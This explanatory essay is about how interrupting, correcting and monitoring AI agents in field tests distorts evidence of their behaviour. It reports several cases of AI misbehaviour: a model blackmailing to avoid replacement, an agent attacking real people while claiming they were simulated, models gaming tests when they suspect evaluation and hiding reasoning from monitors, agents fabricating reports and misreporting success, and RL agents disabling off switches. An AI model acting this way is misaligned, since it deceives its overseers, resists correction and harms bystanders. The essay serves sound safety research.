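Stopping an agent early mostly hides failures that start small. Suppose an agent makes a pricing mistake that costs $20 in the first week and twice as much each week after that. The operator stops the agent once a week's loss passes $100, which happens in the fourth week, after a total loss of $300. If the losses had kept doubling, the shop would have lost $5,100 in eight weeks. They might instead have levelled off at $160 a week, or the agent might have noticed its mistake in the fifth week. The four-week record would be the same in all three cases.

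Some evidence suggests that agents' mistakes accumulate. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested agents that looked up similar past tasks before starting a new one. The agents tended to copy what they found, including errors, and the copied errors then went into memory too. An agent that answered questions about medical records got 13% right when it stored all its work, 17% when its memory never changed, and 39% when it stored only correct answers. All three versions started with the same memory, so a short test probably would not have shown the difference. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and stronger models may make fewer errors to copy.

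Stopping an agent early can also hide a recovery. If somebody had reset Claudius on the morning it said it would make deliveries in a blue blazer, the record would show its breakdown but not its return to running the shop.

### Ending, pausing, correcting and resetting

Ending a run removes everything the agent would have done later. Pausing it removes less, but the surroundings keep changing. An agent paused on Friday might resume on Monday with a spoiled delivery and several angry customers. In the accounts, these problems would then look like the agent's fault, even though the pause caused them.

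Correcting an agent by message lets the run continue, but it also gives the agent information from a person. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 165 web tasks with a requirement missing, then supplied it partway through. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 of the tasks, but it failed 70 of those 91 when it didn't get the message. A field test that counted all 91 as the agent's own successes would credit it for information a person provided. The model also failed 74 tasks despite getting the message, so researchers can't assume that a corrected agent will complete its task. These messages supplied missing details rather than trying to stop harmful actions, so the success rate for safety corrections could be quite different.

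An agent can repeat old mistakes even after someone resets its memory. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how this could happen to an agent that writes rules for itself. The agent acts on a faulty rule, and the record of those actions stays in memory after somebody deletes the rule. The agent then studies the record and derives the same rule again. They found associations consistent with this process but did not show that it caused the repeated errors. In a shop, an agent with blank notes might read a chat history full of discounts and conclude that discounts were normal policy.

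A log should record which kind of intervention took place, because a week with a brief correction provides very different evidence about an agent working alone than a week that begins with a blank memory.

### How interruptions can teach the wrong lesson

A related problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. The owner prefers it to carry boxes in. But it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time spent going outside, carrying boxes in earns 0.5 on average. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although the task and the owner's preference haven't changed.

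Orseau and Armstrong first treat the interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour rather than as an event in the world, like rain. Whether this removes the bias depends on the robot's learning rule.

One common rule, Q-learning, keeps an estimated value for each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate for the latest action towards:

reward + γ × (value of the best action available next)

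Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Another rule, Sarsa, moves the estimate towards:

reward + γ × (value of the action actually taken next)

The difference matters when an operator forces the next action. Suppose carrying a box is worth 1 once the robot is outside, a forced stop is worth 0, and the operator forces a stop half the time. If we ignore γ, Q-learning gives being outside a value of 1, because its formula uses the best next action. Sarsa gives it a value of 0.5, because it averages in the forced stops. If sorting is worth 0.6, the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by replacing the forced action in its formula with one that the robot's own policy would have chosen.

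Their proof for these two rules requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so an operator can't, from the start, interrupt it every time it reaches the same point. They also warn that simply removing interrupted histories from the training data is likely to introduce a bias. Dropping the stopped weeks from the 200-week example causes a similar problem.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the goal as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether a learning method achieves this depends on what it optimises. In its experiments, a method that searched directly for the highest total reward learned to disable its off switch, while Q-learning did not.

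### Agents that learn from notes

These results don't carry over directly to a language-model agent running a shop. The model's parameters usually stay fixed during a field test, so the agent adapts through its notes, without a formula like the ones above. If its notes record that the operator stopped a large order, they describe what actually happened, including the interruption, so in this respect the agent is more like Sarsa than Q-learning. Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested whether such notes make an agent more cautious.

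If experimenters removed the stop from the notes to imitate the corrected version of Sarsa, they still wouldn't know how the large order would have turned out, so they would have to leave the result blank or invent one. Q-learning can ignore a forced stop because it has data on what happens in the same situation when nobody interferes, but the shop has no such data.

The original problem could return if a lab trains a later model on its field-test logs. Developers often train language models with policy gradient methods, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists as not safely interruptible without modification. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all methods of this type are easy to fix. They also leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as a nightly 2am shutdown, which a good agent should prepare for. The AI Village's agents face such interruptions because they run for only four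 hours each weekday.

### When the agent gains by asking

A person with a stop switch can also affect an agent that has never been stopped. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse an agent that aims to do whatever is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and let the person decide.

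Suppose a shop agent can place an order with a 60% chance of making $100 and a 40% chance of losing $80. Placing it immediately is worth $28 on average. If the owner can tell whether the order will be profitable and approves it only if so, proposing it is worth 0.6 × $100, or $60, on average. The extra $32 is the expected loss that the owner prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that leaving the decision to a fully rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

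If the owner makes mistakes, the agent gains less by asking. Let q be the probability that the owner makes the right decision, whether the order is good or bad. Then proposing the order is worth:

(0.6 × $100 × q) − (0.4 × $80 × (1 − q)) = $92q − $32

This is more than $28 only if q is above about 65%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer its passenger an off switch. The agent also gains less by asking when it is already nearly certain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, with an imperfectly rational person, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

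Now suppose the agent could choose a riskier order instead, with an even chance of making $200 or losing $300.

| Order | Agent places it without asking | Owner decides and is always right | Owner decides and is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $28 | $60 | $23 |
| Risky | −$50 | $100 | $0 |

An agent with nobody to ask should place the cautious order. If it has an owner who is always right, it should propose the risky order, because the owner will block that order if it would lose money. If the owner is right only 60% of the time, the agent should place the cautious order without asking.

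The actions an agent attempts therefore don't reliably show what it would do alone. In the perfect owner's shop, the log would show the agent proposing an order with a 50% chance of losing $300. A researcher might call that reckless, although the agent would never place the order unsupervised. Claudius offered a security job below the minimum wage and later used its manager's approval as an excuse. Because the excuse came after the offer, we can't tell whether Claudius was relying on the manager when it made the offer.

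The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an agent has file-deletion code written for either the old or the new version of an operating system. The agent knows which version the code is for, the person knows which version the computer runs, and neither can tell the other. Running the wrong code crashes the computer if it has the old version but fails harmlessly if it has the new one. If the agent always asks before running the code, the best average payoff is 1. If it runs old-version code immediately and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to 1.75. So an agent may do better by sometimes not asking, even when it has good intentions and its overseer is rational.

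These results cover ideal agents that make a single decision and lose nothing by asking. They show that an agent can have a good reason to act differently when a competent person is present, but a language model may not reason this way.

### Takeovers in self-driving cars

Self-driving car companies have dealt with selective stopping for years. In many road tests, a trained driver sits behind the wheel and can take over. California has required companies to report takeovers since 2014, but the counts are hard to interpret. A low count could mean that the car drives well, the roads are easy or the driver reacts too slowly. A nervous driver can raise the count even if the car drives no worse.

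California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that takeover reports are not meant for comparing companies. The department has since dropped the reporting requirement from its rules, which it updated on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly (2026). It explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety.

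Companies must now report takeovers that follow a malfunction in the driving system. The DMV also proposed counting hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. It defined hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second at a rate above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Unlike a takeover count, a hard-braking count defined this way doesn't depend on how nervous the test driver is.

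### Waymo's simulated crashes

Waymo, which runs a self-driving taxi service, went further and estimated what would have happened without each takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained drivers on board, and 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel, up to September 2020.

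For each takeover, Waymo ran the same version of its software on the car's recorded sensor data to work out where the car would have gone. It checked whether that path overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users. An overlap didn't always mean a crash, because the other person might have reacted differently if the car had kept going. When the paths overlapped, Waymo replaced the person's recorded movements with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision. If the simulation still ended in contact, Waymo estimated how serious it would have been.

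The result was 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Two of the simulated contacts replaced real collisions that would have been worse without the takeover, so takeovers prevented an estimated 27 contacts. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, which implies at least 27,000 takeovers. Counting every takeover as a prevented crash would have exaggerated the danger about a thousandfold.

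Ignoring the takeovers would also have been misleading. Five of the eight most serious contacts, those severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, happened only in simulation. The takeovers also changed which kinds of crash happened on the road. Fourteen of the 16 rear-end collisions were actual, but 14 of the 15 angled collisions, which typically happen at junctions, were simulated. A test driver can often avoid a car that pulls out ahead but can do much less about one approaching from behind. The actual crashes alone would have shown little of the risk that Waymo's cars faced at junctions.

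The driverless miles are a weak check on these estimates. At a rate of 46 contacts in 6.1 million miles, we would expect about half a contact in the 65,000 driverless miles, and there was one. That is consistent with the simulations, but also with a much higher rate. Waymo also chose the end of the driverless period to include that collision.

Schwall and colleagues accept that their simulations cannot show exactly what would have happened. Their models of human behaviour produced only one response to each situation, whereas a real driver might have been distracted and responded differently. In one case, a car was driving towards Waymo's vehicle on the wrong side of the road at night. The researchers assumed that its driver was too impaired or tired to swerve, so the simulation ended in a crash that a more alert driver might have avoided. The models are proprietary, and Waymo had an interest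 in the results. Waymo's companion paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), says that the company checks assumptions such as braking performance on closed courses and considers neither simulation nor driving sufficient by itself.

### From seconds to weeks

Waymo's method is easier to trust because each simulation covers only a few seconds. In that time, another driver can do little except brake, swerve or carry on, and Waymo could base its models on data from real crashes and near-crashes. If an operator stops a shop agent from ordering stock, a simulation of what would have happened next would have to cover weeks. The supplier might accept the order, ask for a deposit or never reply, and the agent would respond differently in each case.

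If each simulated reply had a 95% chance of being realistic, a conversation with 20 of them would have only a 36% chance of being realistic throughout. Even 95% may be optimistic, because simulated customers were much easier to deal with than people in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

A trade can also change the prices that everyone else in the market sees. Replaying recorded prices after a stopped trade assumes that the trade would not have affected them. That is reasonable for one small purchase, but it would have been a poor assumption if somebody had stopped all 1,544 agents in DX Terminal Pro that bought the same token within an hour.

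A lab could still rerun a stopped shop agent several times from its last prompt to estimate how often it would have sent the order. To estimate the shop's balance a month later, the lab would also need models of the supplier, the customers and the agent's replies to them. It would have far less data than Waymo for checking those models.

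## Do agents behave differently when they know they are limited or watched?

Another drawback of rerunning a stopped agent from its last prompt is that the prompt may mention an operator who might step in. The rerun then shows what an agent that knows it is being watched would have done next. How much this matters depends on how strongly agents react to knowing about a limit.

### Deterrence, reliance and suspicion of a test

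Suppose a shop agent has a chance to cheat a customer, and its instructions mention that a person reads its messages. It may stay honest because it expects the person to catch it cheating. If this deterrence explains its honesty, the agent should cheat more often when nobody is reading.

Relying on a reviewer has the opposite effect. An agent that expects a reviewer to correct its mistakes may check prices less carefully, just as the agent in the off-switch game can propose a riskier order when a good judge will decide. Its proposals would then contain more errors than it would make alone.

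The agent may also take the limit as a sign that it is in a test. Researchers call a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The effect depends on what the agent thinks the test is for. It might behave impeccably if it suspects a test of honesty, bargain hard if it suspects a test of profit, or stop worrying about harm because it assumes the customers aren't real. Removing the limit may not change this, because an AI running a shop in an AI company's office has many other reasons to suspect an experiment.

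These reactions can occur together. An agent might avoid cheating customers because it could be caught, but be careless with invoices because a reviewer checks them. Comparing profits with and without the reviewer would measure only the combined effect, and might show no difference even if both effects were large.

### The blackmail study

In June 2025, Anthropic published a study in which 16 models worked for fictional organisations and could harm their employers to reach their own goals. In the best-known scenario, a model reads emails revealing that it will soon be replaced and that somebody involved is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, according to a chart that Willison reproduces in *Agentic Misalignment*. Anthropic had deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, and it knew of no such case in real use.

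The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was a test. The model blackmailed far more often when it said the scenario was real than when it said it was being tested. Tests may make models look safer than they are, but this comparison shows only a correlation, because Anthropic didn't choose what the model believed in each run. The model reached its belief in the same reasoning that led to its decision, so something else in that reasoning could have caused both.

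An example with invented figures shows how that could happen. The model reasons carefully in half of 100 runs and hastily in the other half. When it reasons carefully, it notices the contrived details, so it calls the scenario a test 90% of the time, and it blackmails only 10% of the time. When it reasons hastily, it calls the scenario a test 20% of the time and blackmails 80% of the time. Within each half, the belief has no effect on the decision. The model then blackmails in about 23% of the runs it calls a test and 72% of those it calls real, a gap of almost 50 points that the belief did not cause.

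Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested can also make it suspect a test. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of whether agents would cover up fraud and violent crime, asked four models a similar question ten times each. Claude Sonnet 4 always concluded that it was in an evaluation, and GPT-5.2 did so seven times. But the transcripts showed models treating the question itself as a sign of a test, so their answers don't show what they had believed in the main experiment, when nobody asked.

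### Changing only what the agent is told

Experiments that keep the task the same and change one statement about it give better evidence. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report one from OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They first compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents heed warnings and in similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). If the prospect of being caught had been the main influence, they should have done better in the test.

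The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly that it was about respecting warnings. They succeeded only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads. A model that expects planted instructions presumably mistakes a genuine warning for one of them.

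These figures are also correlations, so Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to the success rate. Telling it the correct objective and telling it an incorrect one changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions. The agent's idea of what the evaluators wanted therefore had a causal effect.

Experimenters rarely tell an agent running a shop what they hope to learn, but it can infer this from the limits they set. A warning about bankruptcy suggests that profit matters most, and a rule that a person must approve every email suggests concern about outsiders. Two labs could therefore give the same model the same shop and get different behaviour because their safeguards suggest different objectives.

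A single sentence had a much larger effect in an informal experiment with Anthropic's models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave agents a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

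This seems to conflict with the OpenAI result, but the two experiments used different models and wording. Saying that a benchmark measures *behaviour* is close to naming the objective, and naming the objective also had a large effect in the OpenAI experiment. The result for Fable 5.2 is tentative too, because peralice did the work in a couple of days, used one environment and chose the sentence that had looked most telling in earlier work.

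Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, which nobody had built as a trap, so it may behave best when a temptation looks planted. Most temptations in a shop don't look planted, such as a supplier's error in the shop's favour or a customer forgetting to ask for a refund. A low rate of cheating in obvious traps would be a poor guide to how the agent handles these ordinary temptations.

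Knowing about a monitor can also change what an agent writes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The agents may have been hiding something, or may have become more formal. Either way, researchers who compared a monitored agent with an unmonitored one in a field test would find fewer worrying thoughts in the monitored agent's log, even if both had done the same things.

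That log is often the main evidence. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, notes that developers typically have one model watch another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

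### Telling an agent that the victim is real

During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. After this accident, AISI recreated the situation in simulation and repeatedly edited the agent's summary of events to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

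*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It never made the opposite mistake of arguing that a simulated target was real, The Indian Express reports. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

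This pattern suggests that the model's belief sometimes followed from what it was already inclined to do. That matters for the blackmail study, where the natural reading is that the belief came first, and for any lab that wants to discount bad behaviour because its agent "thought it was a simulation". Järviniemi and colleagues, who found similar results in models from other companies, recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure whatever the agent believed.

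The follow-up experiments were simulations, which complicates their results. The model was right when it called its targets simulated, although its reasons were bad. It may have noticed that the summaries had been edited. The original incident is harder to dismiss because the model attacked real people.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The cause could be improved training or greater awareness of being tested. The difference matters to a shop owner because only improved training would help when the agent believes the shop is real.

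An agent can also wrongly believe that it is in a simulation because it was misinformed. Anthropic describes four incidents in which an evaluation partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. If an experimenter reassures an agent that nothing is real, that is true only if the sandbox works as intended.

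### How often do current models suspect a test?

凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. This is evidence of what the models considered, which is weaker than evidence of what they concluded or did.

Anthropic's own measure for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to capturing an effect on behaviour. An investigator model with access to the agent's internal workings reviewed transcripts of staged audits. A judge model then scored whether the agent treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored high enough to count, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1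 and 32% for Opus 5.

So the 96% and the 43% don't contradict each other, but neither gives the number a field researcher needs. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The audits make the model look better than it is if awareness made it more honest in those choices, and worse if it took risks because it thought nothing was at stake. peralice's result, from a closely related model, points to the first possibility. thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Still, one artificial task can't settle the question for a whole set of audits.

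Other developers' models show the same trend. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

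A model may recognise a test without saying so. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined both how readily models distinguish tests from real use and how well they can do so. A lab that searches its shop agent's log for the word "test" would find only the suspicions the agent wrote down.

### Limits that an agent meets at work

All of these experiments put an agent in a staged scenario and tell it something at the start. A field test has real suppliers and customers, so it should contain fewer of the oddities that reveal that a scenario is staged. OpenAI's data offers some support for this. Infobae reports that models said they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

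Even in the lower range, some models mistook up to about a quarter of real users' tasks for tests. Shop agents may do so more often, because they deal with pranksters, strange requests and staff who seem unusually interested in how they feel about work. Andon Labs also sends its vending agents a daily scheduled message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions, which few employers would send to a shop manager.

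OpenAI warns that models can detect a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools give inconsistent replies. A stand-in wholesaler that answers only during a lab's working hours, never runs out of stock and accepts every tiny order might also make an agent suspect a simulation. Replacing it with a real wholesaler would then change both the replies the agent gets and whether it thinks its orders matter.

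Agents in long tests also learn about limits from experience. Suppose an agent expects its purchases to be reviewed and sees 20 approved in a row. One simple statistical method adds an imaginary approval and an imaginary refusal to the record, which would put the chance of another approval at 21 in 22, or about 95%. An agent that reasoned this way could become less afraid of placing a bad order and less reliant on the reviewer to catch its mistakes, even though the written rule had not changed.

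Language models may not learn this way. The model reads an instruction in its prompt before every action, but a refused order affects later decisions only if it remains in the recent history or the agent's notes. Luna, for example, forgot a handbook it had written. An agent could therefore respond strongly to one sentence about monitoring and hardly at all to three months of being monitored. We can't learn from short experiments which response is more common.

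There is evidence that short tests miss some concerning behaviours. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviours of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, emerged only during later monitored use inside Anthropic. The company had found it hard to test long runs thoroughly in a short time. The model misbehaved while being monitored, so monitoring did not deter it completely.

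Agents also misbehave in ordinary use, where somebody can see it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading checks in around 2% of them, and severe misreporting of success in about another 2%. One agent said it had finished converting a set of software tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert. The problem therefore isn't limited to staged scenarios, but these rates don't show whether the agents would have behaved better or worse with closer supervision, because users differed in their tasks as well as in how closely they watched.

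Andon Labs offers a few cases from its vending machines in which an agent misled the people overseeing it. In one, Lukas Petersson asked an agent for its latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. The agent, which ran on the small model gpt-oss-20b, reasoned at length about whether it could invent one, then sent a made-up link and a summary of the findings. Petersson could have discovered the lie by clicking on the link, but that risk evidently did not deter the agent, perhaps because a small model didn't think that far ahead.

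A stronger model might behave differently if it knew it was being watched. The lab asks its reasoning models to summarise their reasoning, and concedes that a more capable model could realise that people read the summary but not the reasoning. It could then leave its real motives out of the summary. The agents also write notes they are told are private. In principle, the lab could compare these with what the agents write for others, but it doesn't report doing so. The comparison would work only while the agents believed the notes were private.

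### Do agents take less care when somebody will check?

Of the three reactions, reliance has the weakest evidence. To measure it, researchers would have to give an agent the same work with and without an announced reviewer and count the errors in its proposals before anyone corrected them. None of the experiments above did this. Hsu and Arnesen varied the stated objective, peralice varied a line about a benchmark, and AISI varied whether the victim was real. Project Vend and Andon Labs' vending network kept a person in the purchasing process throughout, so neither had an agent without a reviewer for comparison.

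Some agents in the field tests mentioned review when it suited them, as Claudius did over the security job. The vending agent that invented a pricing team also assured Petersson that at least two of the team's members reviewed every price change. But citing a reviewer to reassure someone doesn't show that an agent was less careful because it expected a review.

Even a modest effect could matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes a serious error in 2% of its orders when it works alone and in 6% when it expects a reviewer, who catches four-fifths of the errors. Counting errors in attempted orders would make the agent look three times as error-prone as it is alone. Counting only the errors left in completed orders would give 1.2%, which makes it look better than it is alone. After the reviewer leaves, the error rate falls to 2% if the agent is told, but stays at 6% if it isn't,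 with nobody to catch the errors.

A difference of that size would be hard to see in one shop. Researchers would need about 370 orders under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. At five orders a day, that would take around five months, during which the agent's notes, its customers and possibly its model would also change.

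## What happened when agents ran with fewer limits?

Few field tests last long enough for researchers to see the same project with and without a particular limit. The AI Village, which began in April 2025, is an exception. Its early agents could email anyone, but after its operators changed the rules, later agents had to ask first. The models, goals and audience changed too, which makes the effect of the limit harder to isolate.

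### Two fundraisers

In spring 2025, four agents in the Village had to pick a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that they raised $1,984 in total, with $1,481 going to Helen Keller International and $503 to the Malaria Consortium. A year later, newer, more capable models raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders.

Anyone watching in 2025 could write in the agents' chat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did most of the publicity, decided to thank donors by email but made up an address, and a person had to explain that debugging would not get the message through. According to AI Digest's summary of the campaign, agents also kept typing the subject line into the address box, and people kept stepping in. Other viewers were less helpful and asked the agents for a computer game or maths exercises in Spanish.

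Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the fall in donations mainly to the audience. Viewers, who had given most of the money in 2025, were less excited the second time, partly because they could no longer join the chat and partly because many people now used agents at work. The newer agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
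| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Charity | Helen Keller International and Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1, o3 and others | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and others |
| Chat | Open to viewers | Agents only |
| Emailing strangers | Allowed | Only with approval |
| Running time | About 60 hours, at two hours a day | A similar total, at four hours a day |

The daily running time may matter more than it seems to, because at four hours a day the same total hours fit into half as many days, which leaves less time for word to spread. The 2026 agents also spent weeks with the wrong target. They thought the previous year's agents had raised only $232, a figure from one donation page, and celebrated when they passed it. The 2026 agents had raised $300 when the operators corrected them.

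The limit on contacting strangers could also have reduced donations, although Tekofsky doesn't mention it. Partway through the campaign, the operators introduced a tool for requesting approval, and a bug lost all of the first day's requests. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, which was written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and may contain errors, lists slow approvals among the campaign's difficulties. One of the agents, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), told readers in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* that it was working under "a strict rule" about unsolicited contact with people.

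This limit probably explains less of the fall than the smaller audience does. The 17 donors in 2026 gave $30 each on average, so the agents would have needed about 49 more donors like them to match the 2025 total. Emailing strangers might have brought in a few, but most of the 2025 agents' money came from people who were already watching, even though those agents were free to write to anyone.

Neither fundraiser shows what agents can raise alone. The 2025 agents had fewer limits but far more help than the 2026 agents. Tekofsky's description, "fully autonomous", understates the help the 2026 agents received. For example, a supporter called Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had treated as impossible, and pointed out that the campaign's thank-you letters were misleading.

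Even the date the chat closed is uncertain. Binksmith says it was open until August 2025, but Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, says it closed midway through a merchandise contest that began by June. Anyone using the Village's published data to compare agents before and after the chat closed would have to find the date in the chat log.

### From invented addresses to real ones

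The Village's best evidence about agents without an outreach limit comes from autumn 2025, when the agents were trying to reduce poverty and promote a web game. Over two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained invented claims. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

The agents' false claims grew as they wrote more emails. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* follows their claims about the charity Heifer and the benefits-screening website the agents had built. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told another charity that Heifer had tested how fast the site loaded, when the agent o3 had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 went further and claimed that Heifer had fully adopted the site.

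No experimenter blocked these emails, yet the gap between what the agents attempted and what they completed was as large as an approval step might have made it. The agents' incompetence protected the public, but that protection was bound to weaken as the models improved.

It had weakened by Christmas Day, when the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the Village's logs. The agent found Pike's real email address in the public record of a change to Go's code. It then spent about six minutes, over several short sessions, filling in and sending the email. It had already thanked the creators of two other languages that morning. Another agent, GPT-5.2, sent a thank-you note to an educational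 charity.

Pike responded with a furious public post. The log entries that Willison reproduces show the agent carefully checking that the email had been sent, including that its "Sent" folder had grown from 58 messages to 59, but not checking whether Pike would want it.

Binksmith told Willison that the operators had now instructed the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and that they probably should have done so during the poverty project. He also said people had reacted more negatively than the team expected. The operators could have learned from a sandboxed account that Claude would write such an email, but not how angry it would make the recipient.

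### What the new rule removed from the record

The December rule was only an instruction. Willison first thought the operators should disable the agents' email accounts instead, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register for a free account elsewhere. Because the agents could have broken the rule, later runs provide evidence about whether they obey such instructions, but those runs can no longer show whether a newer model would have left strangers alone without being told to.

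This loss matters because the models were changing quickly. Between the autumn and Christmas, the Village's agents went from inventing addresses to finding real ones. If their judgement about what to send had improved as much by the following spring, or had got worse, the rule would have hidden the change.

The approval tool restored some of this evidence. When the agents were only told not to email strangers, an agent that obeyed left no record of the emails it would have sent. Its requests for approval now provide that record, although the agent makes them knowing that somebody will judge them.

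Even with the approval tool, a test can't show how strangers would react to whatever the agents would have chosen to send, because the operators approve only the messages they consider valuable. If they approve one request in ten, strangers see only the best tenth of the agents' ideas. A business that later let the same agents write to anyone might be surprised by how its customers responded.

### Bengt, the office agent

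Andon Labs has also given some agents more freedom than its early vending machines had. According to Latent Space's interview with the founders, Bengt, an agent that works in the lab's office, has email, money to spend, a terminal for running code, a phone, a camera and internet access. It used these to trade Amazon purchases for data to train a face-recognition system. *When AI Agents Run Businesses* (2026), a summary of the interview, says the faces belonged to the lab's employees and that people monitor Bengt closely.

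A person who approved each of Bengt's purchases might have missed what was unusual about them, because each request would have been for an ordinary product from Amazon. The troubling part, if there was one, was what the agent was trying to get in return. Giving Bengt a wide range of tools shows how it combines them, which a test with only a shop's tools would not.

But Bengt's workplace protects people even where the agent's permissions don't. The employees who sold it pictures of their faces build AI agents for a living, knew what they were dealing with and could easily refuse. Their willingness is weak evidence of how staff at an ordinary company would react to the same offer from an agent their manager had installed.

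Bengt's contact with outsiders is harder to assess. Its web page, Andon Labs' *Bengt*, gives its title as "Head of New Business Opportunities" and says it is evaluating a partnership with a games studio, with investment and acquisition among the options. The page is the agent's own advertisement, and the Village's agents invented partnerships in the same way, so only the studio could confirm that it takes the discussions seriously. If it did, the case might show how an outside organization responds to an agent's proposal, which the lab could not observe when a reviewer blocked one of its vending agents from making a similar approach to MIT.

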